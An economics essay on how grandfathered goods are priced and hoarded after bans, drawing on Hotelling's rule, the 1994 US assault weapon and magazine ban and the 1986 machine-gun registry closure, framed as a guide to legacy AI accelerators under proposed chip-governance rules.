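# Prices and hoarding of grandfathered goods after bans, and what they suggest for AI accelerators

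## Why goods exempted from a ban change in price

When a government bans a product or tightens the standard for it, it usually exempts units made, imported or owned before a set date. This exemption is called grandfathering, and the units it covers are the grandfathered stock. A unit in that stock, even a second-hand one, can gain value on the day the law passes, because nobody can lawfully make another and a buyer who wants one must get it from somebody who already has it. The scarcity premium is the amount that buyer pays above the price of the nearest lawful new substitute of equal performance.

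Some exempted goods have kept rising in price for decades, while others have spiked, as large-capacity magazines did around the 1994 US ban, and then dropped back within a few years.

The same question now arises for computer chips. An accelerator is a chip built for the heavy parallel computation needed to train and run AI, such as Nvidia's H100. A governance feature is a function in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that ships with it) that lets others verify or limit the chip's location or use. One example is location verification, which checks which country a chip is in. Lawmakers have proposed requiring such features, and a requirement needs a start date. Every accelerator shipped before that date would be a legacy accelerator, as powerful as before but no longer produced in that form. Buyers who don't want their chips located might pay extra for one.

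### What the exemption allows

Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation* defines grandfathering by date of manufacture, so that units produced before a set date escape a new rule or face a weaker one. *Grandfathering*, by Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019), defines it as preferential treatment of existing users over newcomers because of their prior use. The difference affects prices because buyers will pay for a privilege that passes to them with the good. If the privilege belongs to the user instead, it adds nothing to the good's price unless the law makes it transferable.

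Exemptions therefore affect markets differently. If owners may keep an item but may neither use nor sell it, its value rests on sentiment and the chance of repeal. If they may use it but not sell it, it can be worth a great deal to them and still have no lawful market price. The 1994 US law on semi-automatic assault weapons let private owners and dealers keep and sell the weapons they held on the day of enactment. It required new weapons to carry serial numbers showing that they were made later, so buyers could tell them from older ones. Machine guns in the United States change hands only under federal registration and transfer rules. Buyers pay partly for the paperwork, and an identical gun without it is not part of the lawful stock.

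Exemptions can also end. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber 2011) distinguishes full grandfathering, which is indefinite, from partial grandfathering, which stops at a triggering event or on a timetable. The buyer of a new lawnmower is fully grandfathered and may run it for as long as it works, whatever standards later mowers must meet. Existing US coal-fired power plants were exempt from the strict emission limits for new plants until their owners modified them. Lawmakers expected many of these plants to retire soon, but controls on new plants were so expensive that owners kept the old ones running for decades and fought over what counted as a modification. In Berkeley, California, the trigger is the sale of a home, which obliges the parties to make energy and water improvements, so a buyer cannot purchase the exemption along with the house. Owners of old underground storage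 tanks had a timetable. They had until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close their tanks, after which they could be fined up to $11,000 a day for running a substandard one. Any price premium for an exemption with a fixed end date must fall to zero by that date.

### From the first rumour to the last unit

People who expect a ban usually start buying before there is any law, and they do so for two distinct reasons. Pre-buying means buying the exempt version before a restriction starts, usually to use it at once, as when a haulage firm orders next year's trucks this year to avoid a more expensive engine. Hoarding means keeping units out of use, either to use later or to resell at a higher price, as when a dealer fills a warehouse and waits. Both produce the same surge in sales. Demand then falls after the deadline if firms have pre-bought, because they don't need to buy again for a while. Hoarded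 units return to the market when the price is high, which limits how far it rises.

Manufacturers also run extra shifts before a ban takes effect. The closest formal result comes from markets in pollution or extraction rights. Costello and Grainger's *Grandfathering with Anticipation* shows that firms have a strong incentive to overproduce beforehand if they expect to receive such rights in proportion to past output. This overproduction can leave the environment worse off than it would be with no regulation. The result is only an analogy for bans, because these firms produce more to earn a larger allotment, whereas a manufacturer facing a ban wants to sell more exempt units. Kremer and Morcom's *Elephants* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion for a storable good. In its model of ivory and rhino-horn poaching, an announcement that enforcement will toughen at a sufficiently distant date may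 set off a rush to poach now.

After the deadline, the lawful stock can only shrink as people use units up, wear them out or lose them. Leakage, which is supply that reaches buyers after the ban through imports, smuggling, relabelling or legal gaps, can still hold the price down. Substitution also limits the price, because at some point, called the choke price, buyers give up the grandfathered good and switch to something else. In Kremer and Morcom's model, the last stored unit sells at the price where demand vanishes or, if somebody can supply an alternative at a steady cost below that price, at the cost of the alternative.

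The price of an exempted good jumps mostly when news of the ban arrives, which may be well before the ban takes effect. If everybody knew that a good would rise from $10 to $15 on July 1, traders would buy on June 30, then on June 29 to get ahead of one another, and their buying would raise the price at once. *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2018) argues that people absorb anticipated changes in supply and demand by moving goods in and out of storage, and that only surprises move the price. An exempted good therefore gains value on the day a law passes to the extent that buyers had doubted the law would pass or had misjudged its terms.

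### Hotelling's rule

How the price behaves after that first jump is a question that the economist Harold Hotelling took up in 1931, in an article about mines. His rule concerns a stock that is fixed and storable. The holder of a unit can sell it today and put the money out at interest, or keep it and sell later. He is content to wait only if the price rises by enough to match the interest he gives up, plus whatever he spends on storage. If P is today's price, r the yearly interest rate and k the yearly cost of storing one unit, the expected price next year must be

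P × (1 + r) + k.

Trading keeps the expected price rising at the rate of interest. If people expected a slower rise, holders would sell now and push today's price down. If they expected a faster one, speculators would borrow money to buy and store the goods, pushing today's price up until the profit disappeared. The original rule for mines has to allow for the cost of extraction. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (2009), a review of the evidence, states that in the benchmark case, with no extraction cost and perfect competition, the market price itself rises at the rate of interest. Goods already in warehouses are close to that case because they don't need to be extracted.

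The rule sets how fast the price rises, and the choke price sets where it ends, so we can work backwards to today's price. If a good has a choke price of $20, no storage cost, and a stock that will last five years, and the interest rate is 10%, its price today is 20/1.1^5, or $12.42. If imports stretch the stock to ten years, today's price falls by 38% to 20/1.1^10, or $7.71.

| Years from now | Price if the stock lasts 5 years | Price if the stock lasts 10 years |
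|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.42 | $7.71 |
| 1 | $13.66 | $8.48 |
| 2 | $15.03 | $9.33 |
| 3 | $16.53 | $10.26 |
| 4 | $18.18 | $11.29 |
| 5 | $20.00 | $12.42 |
| 10 | – | $20.00 |

The imports may also come as a surprise. A buyer who pays $12.42 and holds for two years expects to own a unit worth $15.03. If news then arrives that imports will make the stock last until year ten, the price immediately drops to $9.33, again a fall of 38%, and the buyer has lost a quarter of the purchase price before counting interest. The price then resumes rising at 10% a year.

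The example takes the duration as given, but in a full model price and duration are determined together, because a lower price makes people use more and so runs the stock down sooner. *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (Salant and Henderson, 1978) accounts for this by requiring total consumption along the price path to equal the stock. If demand falls in a straight line to zero at $20, doubling the duration from five years to ten, which gives the 38% price drop, takes more than three times as many units. Doubling the stock extends the supply to between seven and eight years and lowers today's price by roughly a fifth.

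The risk of a price collapse also makes the price rise faster while no collapse occurs. Salant and Henderson wanted to explain why the real price of gold, between 1968 and 1974, repeatedly rose much faster than the interest rate for months and then fell sharply. Governments held about 25 times the peak annual output of the world's mines and might sell at any time, though they sold little or none during those years. A holder facing such a threat needs a higher return in the years when nothing happens. Say a unit costs $10, interest is 10%, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the price halves within the year. The expected price in a year must be $11, so the price without a collapse has to reach $11.67, a rise of nearly 17%. The threat also lowers today's price. For a grandfathered good, the threat might be repeal of the ban or a newly opened import route. Do and colleagues add that the chance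 of seizure has the same effect for smugglers, who have to earn enough on the units they keep to cover those they lose.

Hotelling's rule has had "only limited success" in explaining resource prices (Levhari and Pindyck, 1979, *The Pricing of Durable Exhaustible Resources*). Many of these prices fell for decades, or fell and later rose. A grandfathered stock fits the rule's assumptions better than a copper mine does, because there are no new deposits to find. But leakage adds to supply much as a new deposit would, and often nobody knows how large the stock was to begin with.

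### Goods that earn while they are held

Levhari and Pindyck attributed the misfit to durability. Rhino horn is used up when it is ground into medicine, and a stored horn yields its owner nothing until he sells it, so he gains from holding it only if the price rises. A truck can haul freight for as long as someone owns it. Demand for a durable good of this kind is demand for the stock in circulation, and the owner's yearly cost of holding a unit is interest plus wear, minus any gain in price. In equilibrium, that cost equals the value of a year's service.

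For example, if a truck costs $100,000 and earns $30,000 a year after running costs, and interest and wear each take 10% of its price, the owner has $10,000 left after covering both. The price of a truck in a given condition can therefore fall by about $10,000 in the year and the owner still breaks even. A falling price for an exempt durable good doesn't by itself prove that the exemption is worthless or that buyers misjudged the ban. Salant and Henderson made the same point about gold in a footnote, observing that owners who can rent the metal out need a smaller price rise to keep holding it.

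Earnings also make hoarding expensive. An owner who leaves that truck in a shed gives up $30,000 a year on top of the interest, so speculative stockpiles are likely to be mainly of goods that yield nothing while held. Owners of goods that earn money are more likely to keep them working for longer. Huber cites a study of electric utilities by Nelson and colleagues, which found that regulation raised the age of the plant in service, although total emissions fell. Repairing old goods to keep them in service slows the shrinkage of the stock and so holds down the premium.

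Levhari and Pindyck (1981) found that Hotelling's rule holds for durable resources in competitive markets, reversing the conclusion of the 1979 draft, but stressed that the rule does not imply a steadily rising price. The price generally falls at first as the stock in circulation builds up, then rises as the stock wears out after production ends. A ban cuts the initial fall short. Whether the price then rises depends on demand holding up, and a substitute that gets better or cheaper every year can lower the choke price (the price at which demand falls to zero) faster than wear reduces the stock.

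### What to measure

Five measurements show where a good fits in this scheme, and at least rough values are available for US assault weapons and magazines, machine guns, R-12 refrigerant, ivory, heavy trucks and Nvidia accelerators in China. The stock-to-use ratio, which is the grandfathered stock divided by the quantity used up or demanded each year, roughly indicates how long supplies will last. It underestimates this time when rising prices reduce use. In the straight-line case above, for example, the stock is only 3.2 times the first year's consumption but lasts five years. Leakage must also be measured, because a good with a small lawful stock is not scarce if more can easily come in across the border.

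The choke price depends on the price and quality of substitutes, and on the cost of adding the required feature to an old unit or converting it to a lawful substitute. The trend in substitutes' price and quality matters as much as the current level. Transfer rules determine whether a lawful market price can exist and what share of it pays for the unit's papers. The price path is also informative when compared with the interest rate and the dates of the news. For a good that yields nothing while held, a price jump at the announcement followed by a rise at about the interest rate would be consistent with a scarce stock held by patient owners. A jump followed by a slump would suggest that buyers had underestimated the number of units or the quality of the alternatives.

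## Assault weapons and magazines after the 1994 US ban

On September 13, 1994, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and possession of certain semi-automatic guns and of most magazines that hold more than ten rounds. A semi-automatic gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger and loads the next round automatically. A magazine is the container, usually detachable, that feeds rounds into the gun. Guns and magazines made before the ban were exempt. Congress limited the ban to ten years and didn't renew it, so it expired on September 13, 2004, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group.

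The 1994 ban took effect for assault weapons and magazines on the same day, with the same exemption, but their prices diverged. Assault rifle prices had returned to their old level by 1996. Handgun magazines more than doubled in price between 1993 and 1995, and in 1998 they still cost nearly 80% more than in 1993. The wording of the exemption can't explain the difference, so it must come from supply and from what buyers could get instead.

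### The ban and its exemption

The law banned nine groups of weapons by name, including the Colt AR-15 rifle, the AK series, the Uzi and the TEC-9 pistol, along with exact copies of them. It also banned other semi-automatics based on their features. A rifle that accepted a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two of these: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a grenade launcher, and a flash hider or a barrel threaded to take one. Pistols and shotguns had their own lists of features. ATF, the federal firearms bureau, identified 118 models and calibre variations that the law prohibited.

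*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth 2004), written for the US Justice Department, is the main source on what happened to prices. It points out that the features the ban used to define assault weapons have little to do with how a gun operates. A manufacturer could leave off the flash hider and the bayonet mount and lawfully sell what was otherwise the same rifle. Colt did this with the AR-15. Intratec removed the barrel shroud and threading from its TEC-9 and called the result the AB-10, for "after ban".

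The magazine limit was harder to design around because it restricted capacity, which was what the buyer was paying for. It also affected more of the market. About 40% of semi-automatic handgun models on sale before the ban, and most rifle models, came with a magazine of more than ten rounds or had a version that did.

Owners of exempt guns and magazines could keep or sell them. An early draft of the bill would have required registration when an exempt gun changed hands and banned "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies, but legislators dropped both provisions to win votes. Exempt rifles therefore sold like any other used rifles, and their prices included no paperwork costs, unlike the prices of machine guns from the registry that closed in 1986. Near-copies were also legal, so they could compete with the exempt guns from the first day of the ban.

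The ban was due to expire after ten years, in September 2004. A dealer who expected it to lapse on schedule had to expect the premium on his stock to be gone by then, when manufacturers could resume production. The available price series end in 1998 and 1999, too early to show whether holders began to sell as that date approached.

### How large the stock was

Nobody had a precise count of privately owned assault weapons when the ban took effect. Estimates from around 1990 put the number at about 1 million, or 0.5% of civilian guns, though their definitions didn't quite match the later law. The leading US manufacturers made about half a million more between 1989 and 1993. Koper and colleagues therefore estimate that there were upwards of 1.5 million at the time of the ban.

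The gun trade estimated that at least 25 million large magazines were available in 1995, including parts for repairing and extending magazines. A national survey found that Americans owned about 25 million guns fitted with magazines of ten or more rounds. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the survey included guns with ten-round magazines, which stayed legal, and many owners have several magazines for one gun. The true stock of large magazines may well have been larger.

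Dividing the stock of guns by annual production gives a rough stock-to-use ratio. Roth and Koper (1999), in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, estimate that manufacturers of five common types produced an average of 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993. At that rate, 1.5 million guns equal more than 16 years of production. Most of those guns belonged to people who did not plan to sell, so far fewer were for sale, but guns wear out slowly and higher prices could persuade more owners to sell. The same calculation is not possible for magazines because ATF publishes no production figures for them.

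### How the researchers measured prices

The law called for an evaluation within 30 months. Roth and Koper followed the market up to 1996 in the resulting study, published by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The 2004 report extended their work with price data from two sources.

Koper and colleagues took gun prices from the *Blue Book of Gun Values*, an annual guide that compiles national average prices from gun shows, dealers and collectors. They compared the price of each banned model in as-new condition with the manufacturers' suggested prices for lawful guns. The *Blue Book* doesn't cover magazines, so they collected 1,277 prices for handgun magazines and 674 for rifle magazines from advertisements by eleven distributors in *Shotgun News*, a national trade publication, from April 1992 to December 1998. Any dealer could buy at the advertised prices,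 and shops generally resold within 15% of them.

A simple yearly average would be misleading because it would rise if distributors advertised more Glock magazines, the most expensive kind, even if no individual magazine cost more. The researchers therefore ran a regression, a statistical method that separates the influences on a price. For magazines, they modeled the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted price using the year, the make of gun, the number of rounds and the distributor. For guns, they used the year and the model or maker. Each year's coefficient shows how far prices were above or below the 1994 level for the same goods.

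The table shows inflation-adjusted prices, with each good's 1993 price set to 100. We calculated them from the coefficients of Koper and colleagues. To turn a coefficient into a percentage change, we raise e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient and subtract one. The coefficient for assault rifles in 1993 is −0.15, so their price rose by e^0.15 − 1, or 16%, from 1993 to 1994.

| Year | Assault rifles | Assault pistols | Handgun magazines | Rifle magazines |
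|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 102 | 102 | 121 | 107 |
| 1993 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 116 | 103 | 146 | 173 |
| 1995 | 131 | 104 | 227 | 135 |
| 1996 | 104 | 102 | 195 | 154 |
| 1997 | 104 | 100 | 210 | 127 |
| 1998 | 103 | 103 | 179 | 112 |
| 1999 | 101 | 101 | – | – |

The gun columns are based on only 40 observations for pistols (four models over ten years) and 36 for rifles (four makers over nine years). The magazine columns are based on far more, but they have a gap in 1996 because the researchers couldn't obtain issues for the second half of that year.

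### Why rifles fell back

Assault rifle prices rose 16% in 1994 and another 13% in 1995, then returned to their starting level by 1996. Prices of lawful semi-automatic rifles from Ruger, Remington and Marlin stayed within 4% of their 1994 level, so the spike was specific to the banned type. It also mostly reflected Colt's prices, because Colt made far more of these rifles than the other brands and dominates the weighted average. Prices of Olympic's AR-15 copies rose throughout the decade, while those of most Calico and Feather models gradually fell.

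Annual averages understate how sharply prices moved. In the advertisements that Roth and Koper followed for the first study, prices of AR-15 type rifles at least doubled in the year before the ban and were close to their old level again by late 1995 or early 1996. The *Blue Book* shows a lower and later peak. An annual guide averages out a spike that lasts a few months, and probably also records it late.

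Factories had responded to the high prices. Output of the five common types of assault weapon, including some lawful substitutes, rose from the average of 91,000 to about 204,000 in 1994. Over the same period, output of Lorcin and Davis pistols, two cheap brands that the ban didn't touch, fell by 35%, so a general boom in gun-making wasn't the cause. The extra 113,000 guns could sink the price even though they would have added less than a tenth to a stock of 1.5 million, because most of that stock was in people's homes. The extra guns went to dealers and speculators who meant to sell them. These guns amounted to more than a full year of normal sales.

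*The Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* (Koper and Roth 2002) attributes the fall in prices to this surge. The 1999 summary attributes it partly to the lawful near-copies. The surge and the near-copies arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but the later output of near-copies offers a clue. Output of AR-15 type rifles in 1996 and 1997 was 51% below its level in 1993 and 1994, while total US rifle output rose 8%. Production would have held up if buyers had simply switched to the near-copies. The drop looks like the result of a glut, with dealers still selling their pre-ban guns and having little use for new ones.

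Production then recovered, rising 156% by 1999–2000, and manufacturers made more of these rifles in 1999 than in the rush of 1994. Meanwhile, the exempt rifles didn't become more expensive. By then the near-copies were the better explanation for the flat price, because rifle buyers accepted them. A post-ban Colt fired the same ammunition, took the same pre-ban magazines and lacked only some fittings. The choke price of an exempt rifle was therefore not much above the price of a new one.

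Imported rifles may also have helped to keep prices down. Some foreign semi-automatics, such as modified AK-47s, passed the features test but could still take large military magazines. Imports of these rifles rose from about 19,000 in 1991 to 191,000 in 1993, so many were already in the country when the ban began. An embargo on Chinese firearms cut imports to about 21,000 in 1994, and an executive order ended them in 1998. US production recovered soon after that order, as one would expect if imports had been taking domestic sales.

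### Why pistols look flat

Estimates of how much pistol prices changed depend heavily on the interval between measurements. Roth and Koper found that prices of SWD pistols, a cheap, boxy type, rose by about 47% in the year before the ban and fell by about 20% in the following year. In the 2004 analysis, which used annual data, assault pistol prices hardly changed over the whole decade. The two results are compatible because the peak was high but brief, so it nearly disappears in a yearly average. SWD pistols cost 73% of their late-1994 peak price in 1993 and 79% of it by late 1995. The 2004 analysis also covered a wider range of pistols.

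A flat price can still include a premium if comparable goods are getting cheaper. Koper and colleagues compared assault pistols with Davis and Lorcin models, small, cheap handguns that also sell to buyers with criminal records more often than most guns do. Prices of those handguns fell 13% between 1994 and 1999, so assault pistols gained about 13% relative to them. I would not call that a scarcity premium in the strict sense, though.

  

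Most of the cheap pistols don't take large magazines, and few buyers would have treated them as a replacement for a TEC-9.

The modified versions did not satisfy pistol buyers either. Output of assault pistols and their legal successors fell by 80% between 1993–94 and 1996–97, and by another 35% by 1999–2000. Output of all handguns fell by 47% over the first of these periods. Intratec went out of business after 1999. Overall demand for handguns was falling, probably because crime was falling, and this may have cancelled out a price premium that the shrinking supply would otherwise have produced.

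### Who held the surplus

In the first study, Roth and Koper also looked for indirect signs of hoarding, because nobody counted dealers' stocks. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell 20%, from 4,077 in 1994 to 3,268 in 1995, while trace requests for all guns fell 11%. Thefts of assault weapons, as a share of all thefts of semi-automatics, had declined by about 14% by the spring of 1996. If the extra guns had moved quickly into general circulation, both trace requests and the theft share should have risen. Roth and Koper concluded that dealers and collectors still held most of the surplus.

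This interpretation is reasonable but not conclusive, because police choose which guns to trace and many departments submit very few requests. Still, it fits the fall in prices. Distributors, dealers and collectors had bought the guns expecting them to become expensive collectors' items, and many ended up with guns worth less than they had paid.

### Why handgun magazines stayed expensive

Prices of large handgun magazines rose nearly 50% in 1994 and another 56% in 1995. They then fell unevenly, but in 1998 were still nearly 80% above the 1993 level. Handgun magazines were unusually cheap in 1993, however, and the increase from 1992 to 1998 was about 48%.

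The most obvious reason is that large magazines had no lawful new equivalent. A rifle buyer could get nearly the same rifle without the flash hider, but a pistol owner who wanted a 15-round magazine had to buy one from the exempt stock. By 1995, Ruger, Sig Sauer and Glock had also run out, or nearly run out, of new large magazines.

Magazines are also cheap compared with the guns they fit, which makes their buyers less sensitive to price. A TEC-9 cost about $260 in a shop in 1992 and 1993, and a large magazine for it probably cost $19 or less. Doubling the magazine's price adds at most 7% to the cost of the pair. Someone who has decided to buy the pistol is unlikely to give up the magazine over that, so the choke price can be several times the original price.

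Yet there was no severe shortage. The researchers counted about 103 advertisements per issue for these handgun magazines in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 25 per issue in the earlier years. Part of the increase may be because distributors changed how they wrote their advertisements, or because tired coders missed some in the first round. Even so, distributors had plenty to sell three and four years after the ban. A dealer who had stocked up at the 1995 price had lost about a fifth of the magazines' value by 1998, after inflation.

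Koper and colleagues didn't collect prices for ten-round magazines, so the scarcity premium can't be calculated. They acknowledge that prices for small magazines might have changed similarly, but they think the ban probably caused most of the change they observed.

### Why rifle magazines did not

Rifle magazine prices peaked earlier, in 1994, and by 1998 were about 12% higher than in 1993 and 4% higher than in 1992. The 2004 report gives the 1994 increase as "over 40%", which appears to be a mistake. Its regression puts the 1993 price 42% below the 1994 price, which means the price rose about 73%. With this correction, rifle magazine prices rose more than handgun magazine prices in the year of the ban and then lost most of the gain.

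Koper and colleagues suggest imports, military surplus and weaker demand as causes of the fall in prices. The timing of the imports does not match the fall well. Rifle magazine prices fell by more than 20% in 1995, but only about 71,000 large magazines of all kinds entered the country in 1994 and 1995 together, compared with a stock of 25 million. Imports picked up in 1996, when the price rebounded, although the 1996 price is based on half a year of advertisements. Total imports for 1994–98 were about 788,000, only 3% of the stock.

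Military surplus is a better candidate explanation. Magazines for the US military's M-16 rifle also fit the civilian AR-15, so civilian buyers could draw on stock made for soldiers. Most pistols had no comparable source. The size of the military stock is unknown, as is the number of magazines that manufacturers made before the deadline. Koper and colleagues think magazine production probably surged before the ban, as gun production did, but they have no production data to confirm it. Their argument about demand is also partly speculative. They reason that people more often buy handguns than rifles for defence or crime, and so value extra rounds more in a handgun.

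### Magazines from abroad

The exemption covered magazines made before September 1994, wherever they were stored, so importers could lawfully bring old magazines from foreign warehouses into the United States years later. ATF's figures for commercial imports show how long importers took to make full use of this.

| Year | Large magazines imported (thousands, rounded) | Large magazines approved for import (thousands, rounded) |
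|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 67 | 78 |
| 1995 | 4 | 2,066 |
| 1996 | 280 | 2,795 |
| 1997 | 100 | 1,890 |
| 1998 | 337 | 20,815 |
| 1999 | 3,664 | 13,292 |
| 2000 | 346 | 6,273 |
| Total | 4,798 | 47,208 |

The 4.8 million magazines that arrived equal about 19% of the estimated stock at the time of the ban, and the 47.2 million that ATF approved are nearly twice that stock. Importers may have asked for more than they could find, in case more turned up, so the approvals are not a forecast. But in 1998 anyone holding magazines for a higher price faced the risk that tens of millions more would come in. That kind of risk holds the price down even before anyone sells, as the threat of government gold sales does in Salant and Henderson's model.

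The cutoff date was hard to enforce. Importers had to certify that their magazines were made before the ban, and manufacturers had to put serial numbers on large magazines made after it, so exempt magazines were the ones without a number. If a foreign factory kept producing magazines and left the number off, an inspector could hardly have told them from old ones. Koper and colleagues say only that US authorities could not easily be certain when an imported magazine was made, and they do not estimate how many were new. The incentive to cheat was greatest for handgun magazines because they carried the largest premium.

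About 4 million of the imports came in 1999 and 2000, after the price series ends. More than two-thirds of those held between 11 and 19 rounds, a range that covers almost all large handgun magazines. Koper and colleagues suspect these later imports pushed prices down further. If so, the premium that had lasted four years after the ban was shrinking before the ban expired.

### What the prices did not reveal

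In their first study, Roth and Koper saw magazine prices rise and, without direct data on use, inferred that criminals were probably using fewer large magazines. After obtaining police records from four places, the team acknowledged in the 2004 report that this inference was wrong.

In Milwaukee, guns with large magazines rose from 21% of the guns police recovered in murder investigations in 1991–93 to 32% in 1995–98. In Baltimore, they stayed at around 14% of the guns from violent crimes. In the Anchorage records, the share of large-magazine handguns dipped after the ban, then rose above its old level by 1999–2000. Louisville's records, which begin only in 1996, show no sustained decline either. The four cities are not a random sample, and some of the data sets are small. There were signs of a fall after 2000, but not clearly to below the pre-ban level.

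The price of magazines on sale can double while the number in use stays the same or grows, because a high price discourages new buyers but doesn't remove the magazines people already own. A great many entered circulation in the years before the ban. Among handguns acquired in 1993 and 1994, 38% came with magazines of ten or more rounds, compared with 14% of those acquired earlier.

The banned guns' share of crime guns fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities the report covers, mostly because of a decline in assault pistols, whose annual price had barely changed. There was no clear decline in rifles. Across the four goods, the size of the price rise was a poor predictor of the change in criminal use.

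Koper and colleagues also caution against drawing strong causal conclusions from the market data. Their price and production analyses are largely descriptive, and several things changed at once in 1994, including the embargo on Chinese guns and the start of a long fall in crime. They are more confident that the prospect of a ban raises prices. Debate in Congress alone raised advertised prices by more than 50%, and they expected a proposal to widen the ban to have the same effect on the guns it named.

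### State limits on magazines

Since the federal ban expired, limits on magazine size have been left to the states, and people have rushed to buy when a state's rules were about to change. The most striking case was in California, which had banned the sale of magazines of more than ten rounds since 2000 but let owners keep those they had. Voters ended that exemption in 2016, but a federal judge blocked the change in 2017 before it took effect. On March 29, 2019, the same judge also struck down the ban on sales. He then suspended that ruling from 5 p.m. on April 5 but protected people who had bought magazines in between.

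For one week, Californians could buy magazines they had not been able to buy for 19 years, and they knew the chance might not last. Gun owners' groups, which had an interest in the case, estimated that more than a million magazines came into the state. California doesn't register magazines, so there is no official count to check this estimate against. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the state's ban.

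This kind of rush differs from the one in 1994. Factories in other states could still make large magazines, so buyers were not competing for a fixed national stock, and the national price had no reason to stay higher. Californians also could not lawfully resell to one another after the week ended. Most of the buying must therefore have been for the buyers' own use, or to keep in reserve in case the law tightened again. Washington State's ban, which began on July 1, 2022, similarly lets owners keep their large magazines but prohibits sales within the state. This kind of exemption gives people a strong reason to buy before the deadline but leaves no lawful local market in which to resell at a profit afterwards.

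## Machine guns after the US registry closed in 1986

Civilians in the United States can lawfully buy a machine gun only if it was registered before May 19, 1986, and prices for these guns rose for decades after the cutoff. An M16, the military counterpart of the civilian AR-15, cost about $500 in the mid-1980s, and one sold at auction for $24,150 in 2017. Large magazines received a similar exemption in 1994 but lost part of their premium within four years. Machine guns kept theirs mainly because each exempt gun is listed in a federal register, and no new gun can be added to the civilian part of it.

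### How the register closed

US law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot per trigger pull. The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed each transfer $200, almost $3,800 in 2018 money, and led to a federal register of machine guns and a few other weapons, such as silencers. In 1968 Congress gave owners of unregistered weapons a 30-day amnesty to register them. After that, unregistered weapons were contraband that owners had to surrender and could no longer register, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms*. The government also ended imports of complete machine guns in 1968, except as samples for dealers, according to Iannamico's 2017 article in *Small Arms Review*.

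Before the 1986 ban, US manufacturers could register new machine guns for private buyers. In April 1986, shortly before the House of Representatives voted on a bill to loosen the gun laws, William Hughes, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment to ban the sale of new machine guns to civilians. It passed on a voice vote, according to GBH's *The Decades-Old Gun Ban That's Still on the Books* (2013), and President Reagan signed the bill on May 19. Under eCFR's *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, anyone outside government may possess or transfer a machine gun only if somebody lawfully possessed it before that date. The rule has no expiry date, so machine gun owners, unlike magazine dealers, never faced a scheduled end to their premium.

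### The rush and the count

Manufacturers had only weeks between the vote and the deadline, and Iannamico writes that they "worked overtime" making and registering guns. Auto-Ordnance, a New York firm, made an extra 1,000 Thompson submachine guns, a normal year's sales, just before the cutoff. Only a few hundred were left when Time reported on the collectors' rush in 1986.

The rush also shows up in tax receipts. According to ATF's *Firearms Commerce in the United States* (2019), receipts from transfers and private manufacture under the 1934 act rose from $594,000 in fiscal 1985 to $1,372,000 in 1986 and $1,576,000 in 1987. At $200 each, that is about 3,000 payments in 1985, nearly 7,000 in 1986 and nearly 8,000 in 1987. The receipts include taxes on silencers and other weapons but exclude manufacturers' own registrations, which were untaxed.

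The Los Angeles Times article *New Eye-Catching Weapons Could Be Unavailable* cites federal officials' count of about 127,000 registered machine guns when the law took effect, with a backlog of last-minute applications still to process. ATF's *Data & Statistics* lists about 234,718 transferable guns (those that private individuals may own and sell) as of June 2025. In February 2016, ATF's figure was 175,977, as Folloder reported. Nobody could lawfully have added 59,000 new guns in between, so the difference must come mostly from how ATF searched or classified its records. ATF warns that it can't count a type of weapon precisely because it designed the register to look up individual owners and serial numbers. Some of the listed guns no longer work or have left the country.

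If the 1986 figure is comparable with the later ones, the backlog added between 49,000 and 108,000 guns, an increase of 39% to 85%. Relative to the stock, this is a much larger addition than the surge of assault weapons in 1994. Prices still held up, because buyers had no legal near-copy to switch to once the surplus was on the market.

Few of these guns are for sale at any time. In 1990 ATF processed taxed transfers of about 7,000 registered weapons of all kinds, so at most 4% of transferable machine guns changed hands through taxed transfers that year. The stock also shrinks slowly. Small Arms Review's *182,619* describes a widow who had ATF collect and destroy nearly 100 transferable guns from her late husband's collection.

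### Prices since the 1980s

There is no official price series, so the table combines several kinds of evidence. Iannamico recalls shop prices from the 1980s, and in a later article he averages dealers' 1992 advertisements for new Colt M16A1s. Two catalogue entries from the auction house James D. Julia, *Classic and Original Colt M16A1 Machine Gun (Fully Transferable)* (2015) and *High Original Condition Colt M16A1 Chrome Bore Machine Gun (Fully Transferable)* (2017), give sale prices including the buyer's commission. The 2025 price comes from the online auction site GunBroker's list of top sales (2025).

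*This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year* (Davies, 2018) quotes prices for the other models from the Machine Gun Price Guide, which uses information from dealers, auctions and gun shows. The Thompson M1 is a Second World War submachine gun, the MP5 a more modern German one, and the MAC-10 a cheap American one. The conversion to 2017 dollars uses the US consumer price index and treats prices from the 1980s as 1984 prices.

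| Gun | Date | Price at the time | Price in 2017 dollars | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | Mid-1980s | $500 | $1,200 | Recollection |
| M16 | 1992 | $2,100 | $3,700 | Advertisements |
| M16 | October 2015 | $22,425 | $23,200 | Auction |
| M16 | October 2017 | $24,150 | $24,150 | Auction |
| M16 | April 2025 | $37,026 | $28,300 | Online auction |
| Thompson M1 | 2004 | $9,000 | $11,700 | Price guide |
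| Thompson M1 | 2017 | $27,000 | $27,000 | Price guide |
| MP5 | 2003 | $12,000 | $16,000 | Price guide |
| MP5 | 2017 | $42,000 | $42,000 | Price guide |
| MAC-10 | 1980s | Under $200 | Under $500 | Recollection |
| MAC-10 | 2017 | Over $8,000 | Over $8,000 | Price guide |

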